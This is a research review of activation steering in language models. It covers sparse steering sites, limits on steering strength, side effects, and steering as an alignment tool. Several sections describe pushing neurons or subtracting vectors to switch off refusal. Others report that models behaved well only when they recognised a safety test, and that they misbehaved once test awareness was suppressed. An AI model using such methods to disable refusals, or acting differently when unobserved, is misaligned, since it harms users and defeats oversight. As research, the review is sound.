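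The repetition is necessary because the first ranking is unreliable. Ernst and colleagues took the 16 top-ranked units for translation into French and pushed some of them one at a time. Several lowered the score of the right answer, and the effects did not grow linearly with the size of the push. When they pushed pairs of units from different layers, the best strength differed between the two units. A ranking made from tiny pushes to one unit at a time can't capture these effects.

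The table gives average accuracy on twelve tasks, six where the answer already appears in the prompt and six where it doesn't. The dense vector is an average of the outputs of several important attention heads, injected at whichever layer worked best. It could not be applied directly to Gemma 3.

| Answer in the prompt? | Model | No intervention | Dense vector | 64 units, first ranking | 64 units, refined |
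|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 57% | 66% | 89% |
| No | Qwen3 8B | 4% | 33% | 53% | 87% |
| No | Gemma 3 4B | 1% | – | 72% | 86% |
| Yes | Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 63% | 73% | 98% |
| Yes | Qwen3 8B | 3% | 43% | 65% | 98% |
| Yes | Gemma 3 4B | 12% | – | 74% | 96% |

Sixty-four units are fewer than 0.1% of those available, and between 4 and 32 were often enough. The comparison with the dense vector is a little unfair, because Ernst and colleagues optimised their pushes for each task, while the dense vector is only an average. Their own method is a better test of sparsity, and using thousands of units instead of 64 improved it by at most three percentage points.

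These sites are sparse and spread across layers. Ernst and colleagues could find a set that worked within a single layer when they used 64 or more units, but smaller sets worked much better when the units could come from several layers. Searching only one layer, as most steering research does, would have led them to overestimate how many units the tasks need.

Steering open-ended writing towards a concept took more units. Ernst and colleagues matched recent dense methods on Gemma 2 models with 1,024 units, and got worse results with fewer. When they compared the 256-unit sets they had found for 150 concepts, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets. Similarly, the same three heads serve all six personas. In both cases, the search seems to have found shared components for shaping text rather than separate ones for each behaviour, so damaging one would probably affect many behaviours.

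Facts seem to be distributed across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls facts along several paths. The neurons on those paths mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still see how the model reaches its answer.

Some of the contrast between tasks and facts may come from the experiments themselves. Ernst and colleagues switched a behaviour on, and Shone and Dunlap tried to break one. If a behaviour has five independent paths, a strong enough push on any one of them may produce it, but removing it requires blocking all five. The same behaviour would then look concentrated under injection and distributed under ablation.

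### How far the search decides the answer

The number of sites found to govern refusal depends heavily on how researchers search for them. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction and found that one was enough to control refusal. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looked for neurons and found that about 5% of them mattered for safety, which would be about 17,500 in a model with 350,000 neurons. Copying the activations of those neurons from a safety-trained model restored over 90% of its safety performance. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* used a different detection method and identified less than 1% of all parameters, mostly in the attention layers.

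These findings are compatible, though safe behaviour covers more than refusal. Projecting out one direction can cancel the contributions of thousands of neurons. Refusal is therefore concentrated in the sense that editing one direction can remove it, but distributed in the sense that removing it by switching off neurons would take many of them. Anyone with the model's weights can use either method.

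The results also tend to reflect the limits of each search method. Izawa and colleagues compared heads only within the layer where the persona vector turned, Ernst and colleagues considered only attention outputs, and Doan and colleagues chose the sparsity themselves. None of these searches could have shown that a behaviour has no small site, or that it has many equally good ones elsewhere.

With that allowance, the evidence that a few sites govern a behaviour is strongest for persona in Qwen2.5-7B, where injection and ablation point to overlapping sets of heads, and for refusal when the unit is a direction. For persona in Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence comes from injection alone. Small sites can switch on simple tasks, but it is much less clear that the model depends on those sites when it works from examples. The evidence on facts is against concentration. For traits such as power-seeking and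 wealth-seeking, the masks show only that a steering vector can work without most of its coordinates, which is weak evidence about how many places in the model produce the trait.

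## When a push at one site works and when it breaks the output

Even at a well-chosen site, a push that is too weak doesn't change the behaviour, and one that is too strong makes the model repeat itself or write gibberish. Liu proposes a rule, the control-window law, for when a push on a single feed-forward neuron can change the behaviour without breaking the output.

### The control window

Pushing a neuron with strength t adds t v to the residual stream vector h, where v is the neuron's fixed vector. The strength at which the push is exactly as long as h is the coherence budget,

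B = |h| / |v|

where the bars denote length. The dose is then simply the strength measured in budgets:

g = t / B

(Liu calls g the coupling and uses "dose" for t.) Because later layers use only the stream's direction, Liu measures a push by its alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the pushed stream and v. If v is at right angles to h, Pythagoras gives

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

A dose of 2 gives an alignment of 0.89, and no dose can take it past 1.

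The behaviour changes at one level of alignment, the trigger, and the text becomes incoherent at another, the ceiling. A push can control the behaviour and keep the text coherent only if the trigger is lower than the ceiling.

Suppose h has length 100 and v has length 2, so the budget is 50. A trigger of 0.3 needs a dose of 0.31, which is a strength of about 16. If the text collapses at 1.5 budgets, the limit is a strength of 75 and the ceiling is 0.83, well above the trigger. Gemma 3 4B collapses at about 0.31 budgets, which here is a strength of 15.5 and a ceiling of about 0.30. The window is then closed, or so narrow that a small measurement error would determine whether it is open.

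Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition, since coherent control just means that the behaviour changes before the text collapses. The rule becomes useful only if someone can predict the trigger or the ceiling. Liu predicts the ceiling from the weights and one ordinary run of the model, but gives only rough values for the trigger, about 0.3 for switching language or arithmetic operation and about 0.6 for locking answers into a fixed template. One neuron that locks answers in this way makes a small Qwen model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible".

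### From addition to multiplication

The clearest example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that affects which arithmetic operation the model performs. Given "3+4=", the model normally adds. Once the alignment passes 0.3 to 0.4, the model writes "3×4=12" instead. The alignment's ceiling is about 0.84. A program can check these answers exactly, so nobody has to judge whether the behaviour has changed.

The product is correct, so the push did more than damage the model's addition. Liu interprets the neuron as selecting an operation that the rest of the network then carries out. Pushing ten random neurons from the same layer, with similar budgets, never caused the switch. Pushing the chosen neuron caused it even when the prompt contained worked examples of addition.

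The switch appeared at the eighth token of the reply, and pushing harder did not make it appear sooner. None of the 13 strengths that Liu tried produced it within the first six tokens, so a test of only the next token would have missed it. By contrast, a neuron that switches Qwen3 4B from English to Chinese usually acts on the first token.

When Liu stopped the push partway through, the arithmetic mostly returned to addition, but the Chinese replies stayed in Chinese. The text already generated seems to explain the difference. Given a Chinese opening and no push, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

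Many behaviours may have no such neuron. To find one that would make Llama answer in JSON, a structured data format, Liu tested 1,200 neurons directly and screened 57,344 by their effect on the first token. None produced valid JSON on most prompts, although the model did so when asked. A search for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed. A few lists came out in descending order, but rarely unless the largest item was already first, and many unrelated neurons had the same effect.

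### Why the text collapses

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that adding the same vector at every token with ever greater strength eventually makes the output independent of the prompt, because rescaling removes everything except the vector. In the paper's experiments on eleven models, a very strong push towards joy put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens.

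But text collapses well before that extreme. At 1.5 budgets, the part of the stream at right angles to v still makes up 0.55 of its rescaled length, which leaves much of the original information in place. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the collapse differently, proposing that a large push moves the activation outside the region that later layers can decode reliably. It assumes that reliability falls as the push grows, and doesn't derive this from the architecture.

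On this second account, the direction of a push should matter as well as its size, and some evidence supports this. Izawa and colleagues found that text from Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence earlier and more steeply when they strengthened a persona than when they suppressed it. If v is at right angles to h, the budget predicts the same ceiling for both pushes, because they have the same length. Liu also found neurons where pushing in only one of the two directions caused early collapse. The budget therefore seems to predict the approximate size of the limit but not its exact value.

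Damage also begins long before the ceiling. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that for small pushes the loss increases with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. On a million tokens of web text, the measured loss followed the same curve near zero strength and leveled off at very large strengths.

### How well the predictions held

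Liu first measured the collapse point for 24 random neurons in each of six models, then added Mistral and Phi. Liu counted text as collapsed when too few of its word pairs were distinct. The participation ratio in the table is roughly the number of coordinates over which the stream's squared length is spread. The last column shows the average collapse point converted into an alignment.

| Model | Participation ratio | Collapse point, in budgets | Ceiling |
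|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 5.4 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.7 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.1 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 18.7 | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 27.5 | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 184 | 1.79 | 0.87 |

Seven of the eight models collapse at similar doses. Gemma is the exception because nearly all of its stream's length lies in one coordinate. On the usual definition, a participation ratio of 1.1 means that in a stream of length 100, all the other coordinates together have a length of about 22. A push of 31 is 1.4 times that length, which is close to the ratio at which the other models collapse.

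The budget predicted collapse strength less reliably for individual neurons, explaining 97% of the variation within Gemma but only 40% within Llama and 25% within Phi.

For a stricter test, Liu committed to predictions for 15 more neurons related to safety behaviour, across five models, before pushing any of them. The average error in the predicted ceiling was 0.14, or about 0.07 excluding the last fifth of the layers. Liu correctly predicted whether the window was open or closed for 11 of the 15 neurons, while always guessing "open" would have been right for 10.

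Simple rules do as well as the method on Liu's figures. Guessing a ceiling of 0.83 (1.5 budgets) for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for the two Gemma neurons also gives an average error of 0.14. Guessing "open" everywhere except in Gemma gets 12 verdicts right. The test therefore supports measuring strength in budgets and accounting for how fragile a model family is, but it provides little evidence that the method can tell a controllable neuron from an uncontrollable one in the same model.

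None of the 15 neurons broke the rule by Liu's criteria. One appeared to, because it gave coherent control even though its trigger was above its ceiling. Liu measured it again and found that the recorded ceiling was for a push in the opposite direction, which collapsed the text without changing the behaviour.

### Three ways a window closes

A push at one site may make the text break down before the behaviour changes, as happens in Gemma 3 when someone injects a neuron's vector directly into the residual stream.

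A single neuron may also be too weak to change the behaviour. Gemma 3 rescales its feed-forward outputs, which caps what any one neuron can contribute. However high Liu forced a neuron's activation, the alignment never passed 0.19, and the text stayed coherent with no change in behaviour. Someone with the weights can bypass this cap by injecting directly into the residual stream, but then runs into the low ceiling.

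A push can also fail because it comes too late in the network. Pushing two neurons near the end of Qwen models had no effect at any strength that left the text coherent, apparently because too few layers remained to turn the push into a change of behaviour.

Testing a site at a badly chosen strength can make it seem that no strength works there, even when some do. With a budget of 50, a test at strength 100 would break the text in most of these models, even if a strength of 40 would have given clean control. One of Liu's four wrong verdicts arose this way, from an earlier test at a fixed strength.

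### What sets the trigger

Liu tried to predict triggers from the model's response to pushes too small to change its behaviour. This failed because pushing random neurons from the same layers produced almost the same response as pushing controlling ones.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) had partial success with sparse autoencoder features. They recorded the smallest strength at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with directions close to those of many others needed less strength. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a push of 2 along the first is also a push of 1 along the second. When neighbouring features promote the same behaviour, a weaker push can therefore trigger it.

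The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and there was none at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B. Even the strongest correlation could only help rank features by required strength, not predict how much any one feature would need.

### Why the gradient misses controlling neurons

Testing every neuron at several strengths is slow, so researchers often rank neurons by gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small push. But in the arithmetic example, the neuron that turns addition into multiplication ranked last among 61 candidates.

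A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a push of strength t raises the score for multiplication by 0.1 t when applied to neuron A and by 0.01 t² when applied to neuron B. At t = 0, A's gradient is 0.1 and B's is zero. At a strength of 16, pushing A raises the score by 1.6 and pushing B raises it by 2.56. If the model switches when the score has risen by 2, pushing B causes the switch at a strength of about 14, while pushing A requires a strength of 20.

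The real neuron's effect also develops over eight tokens, so a gradient computed from the next token captures little of it. Liu explains more generally that controlling neurons tend to write at right angles to the direction from which the model finally reads the behaviour, and that later layers turn this push into a decision. The arithmetic neuron is a partial exception because some of its push lies along the direction the model reads.

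Liu also argues that gradient rankings favour neurons prone to collapse, since neurons with long vectors get high scores and have small budgets. This argument is weaker because, by Liu's own rule, halving the budget halves the strength needed for both the trigger and collapse, so the window is still there. A small budget mainly makes it easier to overshoot.

The problem affects refusal as well as arithmetic. In one Qwen model, the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of the four neurons known to control refusal, and 15 of the 20 had no useful effect.

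Independent work supports the general point. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied gradient estimates of what happens when an activation changes by δ. The true effect is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ + smaller terms

where H contains the second derivatives of the output score. A gradient ranking keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that the second causes most of the error, and that it comes from the layers after the site, not from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two kinds of curvature were almost uncorrelated. Computing the second term for the whole network, in several small steps, cut the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

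How well a component's gradient predicts its causal importance depends on the task. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 on a reversal task but only 0.27 on sorting. Ernst and colleagues found it useful to rank by gradient first, though they had to refine the ranking with larger pushes. A large gradient is therefore a reason to test a neuron, but neurons with small gradients may matter too.

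### Refusal can stop without a usable answer

Coherent text is a low standard for judging whether a push has overcome refusal, because a model can stop refusing a request and still provide nothing useful. Liu tested six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on 24 harmful requests each. Pushing any of the six could stop refusals while leaving the text fluent, but Liu judged that only three led to actionable content, meaning specific information that would help someone carry out the request. Pushing one of the others stopped refusals 62% of the time but produced no actionable answers.

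In the Qwen models, none of the apparent successes had actionable content. Some replies counted as successes only because they lacked the usual opening words of a refusal. An attack success rate based on whether the model refuses can therefore greatly overstate the harm. Any actionable content appeared later in the reply, so a rate based on the start of the reply can also greatly overstate the harm.

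### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt trained one vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. Increasing the strength can therefore end one behaviour by starting another, while the text stays coherent. The top of a control window, which covers only one behaviour, is therefore not necessarily the strength at which the output breaks down.

A mild version of this can occur even if every layer responds linearly. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 3, 2 + a and 2a, where a is the strength of the push. The first token leads until a reaches 1, the second leads until a reaches 2, and the third leads after that. The second token's probability rises from 26% at a = 0 to 45% at a = 1.5, then falls to 12% at a = 4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens' probabilities follow this kind of curve in their simplified model, and observe the same pattern in real models.

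Hewitt reports two vectors whose sum steers for an unrelated task, which is harder to explain this way. In a linear model, the sum would only combine the two vectors' effects. He concludes from this result that researchers should not rely on directions to have fixed meanings.

One might object that gradient descent can find strange vectors that no ordinary method would produce. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who calls them unnatural should define "natural". This is a fair challenge, but it leaves open how often an ordinary steering vector changes its meaning with strength, and he accepts that some directions may behave linearly. So a sweep of strengths should check for more than the intended behaviour, or it could miss a new one that appears partway through.

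### Directions that steer the wrong way

Steering can also move a behaviour in the wrong direction while the text stays coherent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering Gemma 2 2B had almost no effect at layers that were very sensitive to small disturbances. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures to sensitive directions within a steering vector.

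They measure how the behaviour responds to small changes in the steering vector v, using a loss that is low when the first token of the reply fits the intended behaviour. The steering Hessian is the matrix of this loss's second derivatives with respect to v. The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the sharp directions, along which small changes can affect the output strongly, and differently from prompt to prompt. Small changes along flat directions have little effect.

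Azizi and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors for four behaviours at three layers in each of three models, for 36 conditions in total. The sharp part made up only about 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length. For example, if a vector of length 10 has 4% of its squared length in sharp directions, that part has length 2. Removing it leaves a vector of length 9.8 that points almost the same way.

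Steering with the sharp part alone gave the wrong result on 53% to 100% of prompts, depending on the condition. The lower end of that range is weak evidence, because random directions also gave the wrong result 60% to 86% of the time in most conditions. The results from whole replies are more convincing. Removing the sharp part improved the steering in all 25 conditions tested, and the improvement was largest for refusal. A vector meant to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse more harmful requests lowered its refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%. With the sharp part removed, the same vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%.

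When Azizi and colleagues subtracted the vectors to weaken refusal, the cleaned versions were again more effective than the originals. The correction can therefore make steering more reliable for attackers as well as developers.

These results can be consistent with the arithmetic case, where a neuron with almost no gradient works through curvature. High curvature means only that the response changes quickly, which could produce a clean switch or an erratic one. Liu also found Qwen neurons with high curvature that had no effect on arithmetic when pushed. Neither the gradient nor the curvature can replace a test at the intended strength.

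### Dose and control energy

The dose limit resembles a limit on control energy, the sum of squared inputs. In the example with a budget of 50, the trigger takes an energy of about 250 (roughly 16 squared), and the text collapses at 5,625 (75 squared). Control is possible because the trigger takes less energy than the collapse. As in a linear network, a site that can have an effect in principle is still useless if the push it needs is too large.

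Transformers respond to larger pushes differently from linear networks, where doubling the input doubles the effect and any energy limit comes from the actuator. In a transformer, the limit comes from the model itself, because rescaling makes each further push less effective and too large a push destroys the text it was meant to steer. The damage from several pushes also may not add up the way energy does across inputs. Liu found that equally strong pushes on several neurons tended to conflict and collapse the output, even when pushing each neuron alone worked.

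A limit on steering strength may most affect people who want precise control. In the earlier example with two sites that affect refusal and formality, changing refusal alone took a strength of up to 3, but less than 0.2 was enough if formality could change too. If the output broke down at a strength of 1, it would be impossible to change refusal alone but still possible to change it along with formality.

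## How well steering works as an alignment tool

A steering method can change the behaviour it targets and still be a poor alignment tool, because the change may disappear on new inputs or other behaviours may change along with it. Developers can also prompt or fine-tune a model, so steering has to offer something those methods don't.

### Steering against a well-written prompt

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept into their replies to ordinary instructions. Nineteen of the methods change activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the weights. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of example replies, one with the concept and one without. Another model scored the steered replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept.

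Yang and colleagues' evaluation suite, SteerScope, also measures eleven side effects: changes in the relevance and fluency of replies, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, strict instruction following, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. They express each change as a share of the measure's range and average all eleven, so a composite side effect of 0.10 means the measures got worse by ten percentage points on average.

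Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the reference baseline also had a larger composite side effect. The baseline is a prompt, a short instruction that a language model writes for each concept and that goes before the user's request. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which learns to mimic a prompt's effect on the activations, was one that expressed the concept more strongly than the baseline. Applied at every layer, it raised the concept score by 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

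The composite depends on how much each measure counts, so Yang and colleagues also drew a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method, including fine-tuning, beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. The prompt was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws when every set of weights was equally likely. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it was unbeaten in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore prefer another method.

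One advantage of steering over prompting is that most steering methods have an adjustable strength. Raising it generally increased both the concept score and the side effects. Methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent tended to offer better trade-offs between the two than vectors computed from averages.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated measures. In the smaller model, some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but the gain vanished or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. The gain therefore seems to depend on the concept rather than on any small disturbance.

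The comparison may be somewhat unfair to steering. Prompts are well suited to requesting a topic, but a trait such as honesty may be harder to request. The single-layer methods also intervened at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger. Interventions near the end of a network often come too late to work. However, no activation method beat the prompt in the larger model either, where layer 20 is a more favourable place to intervene.

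### Whether the effect holds on new inputs

Yang and colleagues then tested each method on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, using the strength that had worked best for that method on English ones. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model. The relevance columns show the drop in relevance, which is scored from 0 to 2 and measures whether the reply addresses the user's request. The last column uses an overall score that combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, and is zero if any of them is zero.

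| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Share of overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned adapter (LoRA) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Prompt-mimicking, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
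| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

With most methods, the concept came through about as strongly in the other languages, but the replies were less relevant to the user's request. But with FLAS, which uses an auxiliary network to compute the push from a description of the concept, the concept came through much less. With the plain difference of means, the loss of relevance more than doubled, which measuring only the concept would have missed because its strength did not change.

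In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) studied behaviours closer to alignment, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj computed difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and each direction of steering, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect without lowering the score on any of three benchmarks by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions.

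Steering affected behaviour almost equally on new questions. It moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the strength and 12.4 points on the new ones. Capabilities were harder to preserve. With a budget of 1 point, Raj found a usable strength in only 24 of 56 cases, and only nine of those passed the new tests of both behaviour and capability. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with a budget of 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

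Some of the failures at the 1-point budget may be statistical. A setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the budget. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. The average loss is zero, but the interval still extends about one point below zero, so a harmless setting could fail.

Staying within the budget did not protect capabilities outside the three benchmarks. At the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points. But the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

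Steering also worked less well when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. A language model scored these replies from 0 to 4 without being told which ones Raj had steered.

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

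Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering against hallucination seems to have slightly increased it. Panickssery and colleagues tested the same kind of vectors mainly on multiple-choice questions, where a vector only has to shift the model's choice between two prewritten answers.

Raj's study supports Yang and colleagues on the drawbacks of steering, but it did not compare steering with prompts, so it does not show whether a prompt would have done better.

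A steering vector can also be unreliable because of how researchers choose it. They often pick the direction that best separates examples with a concept from examples without it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that a direction can separate the examples very well and still produce the opposite behaviour when used for steering. It recommends checking how the model's internal representations respond to steering before deciding whether to add or subtract the vector.

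Vectors for what is supposedly the same behaviour can also point in different directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning mention what influenced its answer. Each vector came from examples with a different kind of cue that could sway the model. Three of the four vectors were similar in Gemma 3 12B, the only model whose behaviour changed with steering. In smaller models, the vectors were not consistently similar. A shared direction may therefore be a sign that a vector has captured something general, but one successful model is weak evidence for this.

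### How one behaviour pulls on others

SteerScope's side effects are mostly losses of quality, but steering for one trait can also change others, which researchers call entanglement. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark later renamed SteeringSafety, evaluates methods for steering bias, harmful output and hallucination. It also measures their effects on secondary behaviours, such as sycophancy and commonsense morality.

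Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured entanglement among 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. About 50 of the behaviours in each model had a steering vector that reliably changed its target behaviour. Ong and colleagues applied each of these vectors at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and a language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This produced a matrix for each model, with a row for every steered behaviour and a column for every measured one.

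Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, compared with nine for harmful-intent detection.

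A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Many vectors make replies either more elaborate or more terse, so initiative and depth of explanation rise together while concision falls. Reply length explains at most 19% of the effects, so the vectors change more than length. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern.

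Many side effects of steering are asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors where steering each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

The cosine between steering vectors A and B doesn't reliably predict whether they will interfere, although people commonly assume that dissimilar vectors won't. Cosine is symmetric, so it can't predict when A's effect on B and B's effect on A will have opposite signs. The best cosine-based predictor explained only 23% of the variation. Raj found something similar among seven behaviours, where the cosine correlated weakly (0.29) with the signed side effect and almost not at all with its size.

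Ong and colleagues forecast side effects by treating the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour i has its steering vector v_i. The measured behaviour j has a probe r_j, a direction that recognises the behaviour in the activations of a later layer. A matrix W, fitted to ordinary text, estimates how a change at the steered layer looks by the time it reaches the later one. The forecast is then

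effect of i on j = (W v_i) · r_j

Suppose for simplicity that W changes nothing, that A has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and that B has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, and steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so a cosine check would predict that steering towards either one has no effect on the other.

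The method needs only one or two thousand ordinary replies, compared with about 128,000 steered replies to measure a full matrix. For unseen steering vectors, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Two measurements of the matrix correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.91. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be strongest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

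Ong and colleagues call side effects "largely predictable", which seems too generous. Their forecast can help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests because it has the wrong sign in a quarter of its strongest cases. It is also worse at finding the largest effects than a simple list of which behaviours usually change the most, although making that list requires steered replies. The scores, which came from a language model, are another weak point. A second model agreed closely with them, but human raters reproduced their ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

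Steering can damage other behaviours, including refusal, though *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) finds that researchers can isolate and reduce the damage to refusal.

### Sparse sites on the same tests

Nearly all of these results come from vectors that act on a whole layer. Raj and Ong and colleagues tested only such vectors. SteerScope includes the method of Feng and colleagues, which steers selected individual numbers inside the model, in this case ten. In the smaller model, this method raised the overall score on English prompts by less than 0.1, the threshold for inclusion in Yang and colleagues' comparison of languages. Nine other activation methods also fell below that threshold.

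Feng and colleagues had much better results with up to 100 units. The difference may come from the model, the task or the number of units. Ernst and colleagues also needed far more units to steer towards a concept than to switch on a simple task, so very sparse steering may be poorly suited to making a model write about an arbitrary concept.

The evidence on text quality is more favourable, since Izawa and colleagues could steer personas through style modulation heads with less damage to the text. But none of these studies measured how steering a few heads or neurons affects dozens of other behaviours. Ernst and colleagues found heavily overlapping sets of units for different concepts, which is some reason to expect side effects there too.

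### Restoring honesty and compassion

Steering has a clearer advantage when the developer can't trust the prompt. Many applications use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. If someone writes a malicious one, steering could still correct the model's behavior because it acts inside the model.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B under malicious system prompts. The prompts told the model to cover up a mistake it had made or to be dismissive of a distressed user. The researchers extracted one direction for honesty and one for compassion, each from 50 training scenarios, and compared three ways of steering along them.

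Suppose a threshold of 2 along the honesty direction separates honest tokens from dishonest ones, and three tokens have readings of −1, 1.5 and 3. Uniform steering adds the same amount to every token, so adding 3 gives 2, 4.5 and 6. A second method moves every token below the threshold to a fixed target, so a target of 4 gives 4, 4 and 3. A third method reflects those tokens across the threshold, which gives 5, 2.5 and 3. Both selective methods leave the already honest token alone and move the most dishonest token the furthest.

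In Llama, all three methods substantially restored honesty and compassion. At the best layers, honesty reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion about 71 to 78, while coherence stayed between about 87 and 95. Herbster and colleagues point out that Siu and colleagues' benchmark does not score coherence. Without such a score, a model could appear less harmful only because its output had become incoherent.

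The differences between the methods became clearer in longer conversations. In one test, a simulated user questioned the model over five turns about a failure it was concealing. In another, a distressed user sought support over ten turns. Uniform steering made the model repeat itself a lot, both within replies and across turns. The selective methods caused much less repetition while keeping the model honest or compassionate. Uniform steering also damaged general capabilities the most.

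The honesty direction worked well outside the setting it came from. Steering with it raised scores on an established honesty benchmark and reduced deception in a multiplayer game based on *Among Us*, where some players have to hide their role. It doubled the rate at which auditors discovered behaviours that other researchers had trained models to hide. It also restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The direction came from the original, aligned model, so a developer could compute it before the model becomes misaligned.

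This is the strongest evidence here that steering can be useful for alignment, though it has limits. Herbster and colleagues measured success against the same model with an honest system prompt, so the aim was to recover what a good prompt already achieves. The defence works only while the developer runs the model, because anyone with the weights can run it without the steering. The steering acted on whole layers, so the experiments don't show whether steering a few neurons or heads would be enough.

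### Steering a model that suspects a test

Developers also use steering to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. A model might behave well only because it recognises a safety evaluation. Telling it that the situation is real may not help, since a model that suspects a test has no reason to believe the prompt.

*Balancing rigor and utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in an evaluation, apparently because it recognised the test. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness, the rate rose to 8%. If the subtraction changed only the model's test awareness, 8% is a better estimate than zero of how often it would misbehave in real use.

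*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness in three open models changed how often they complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task. When the harmful task was hypothetical, steering towards awareness made the models more likely to carry it out.

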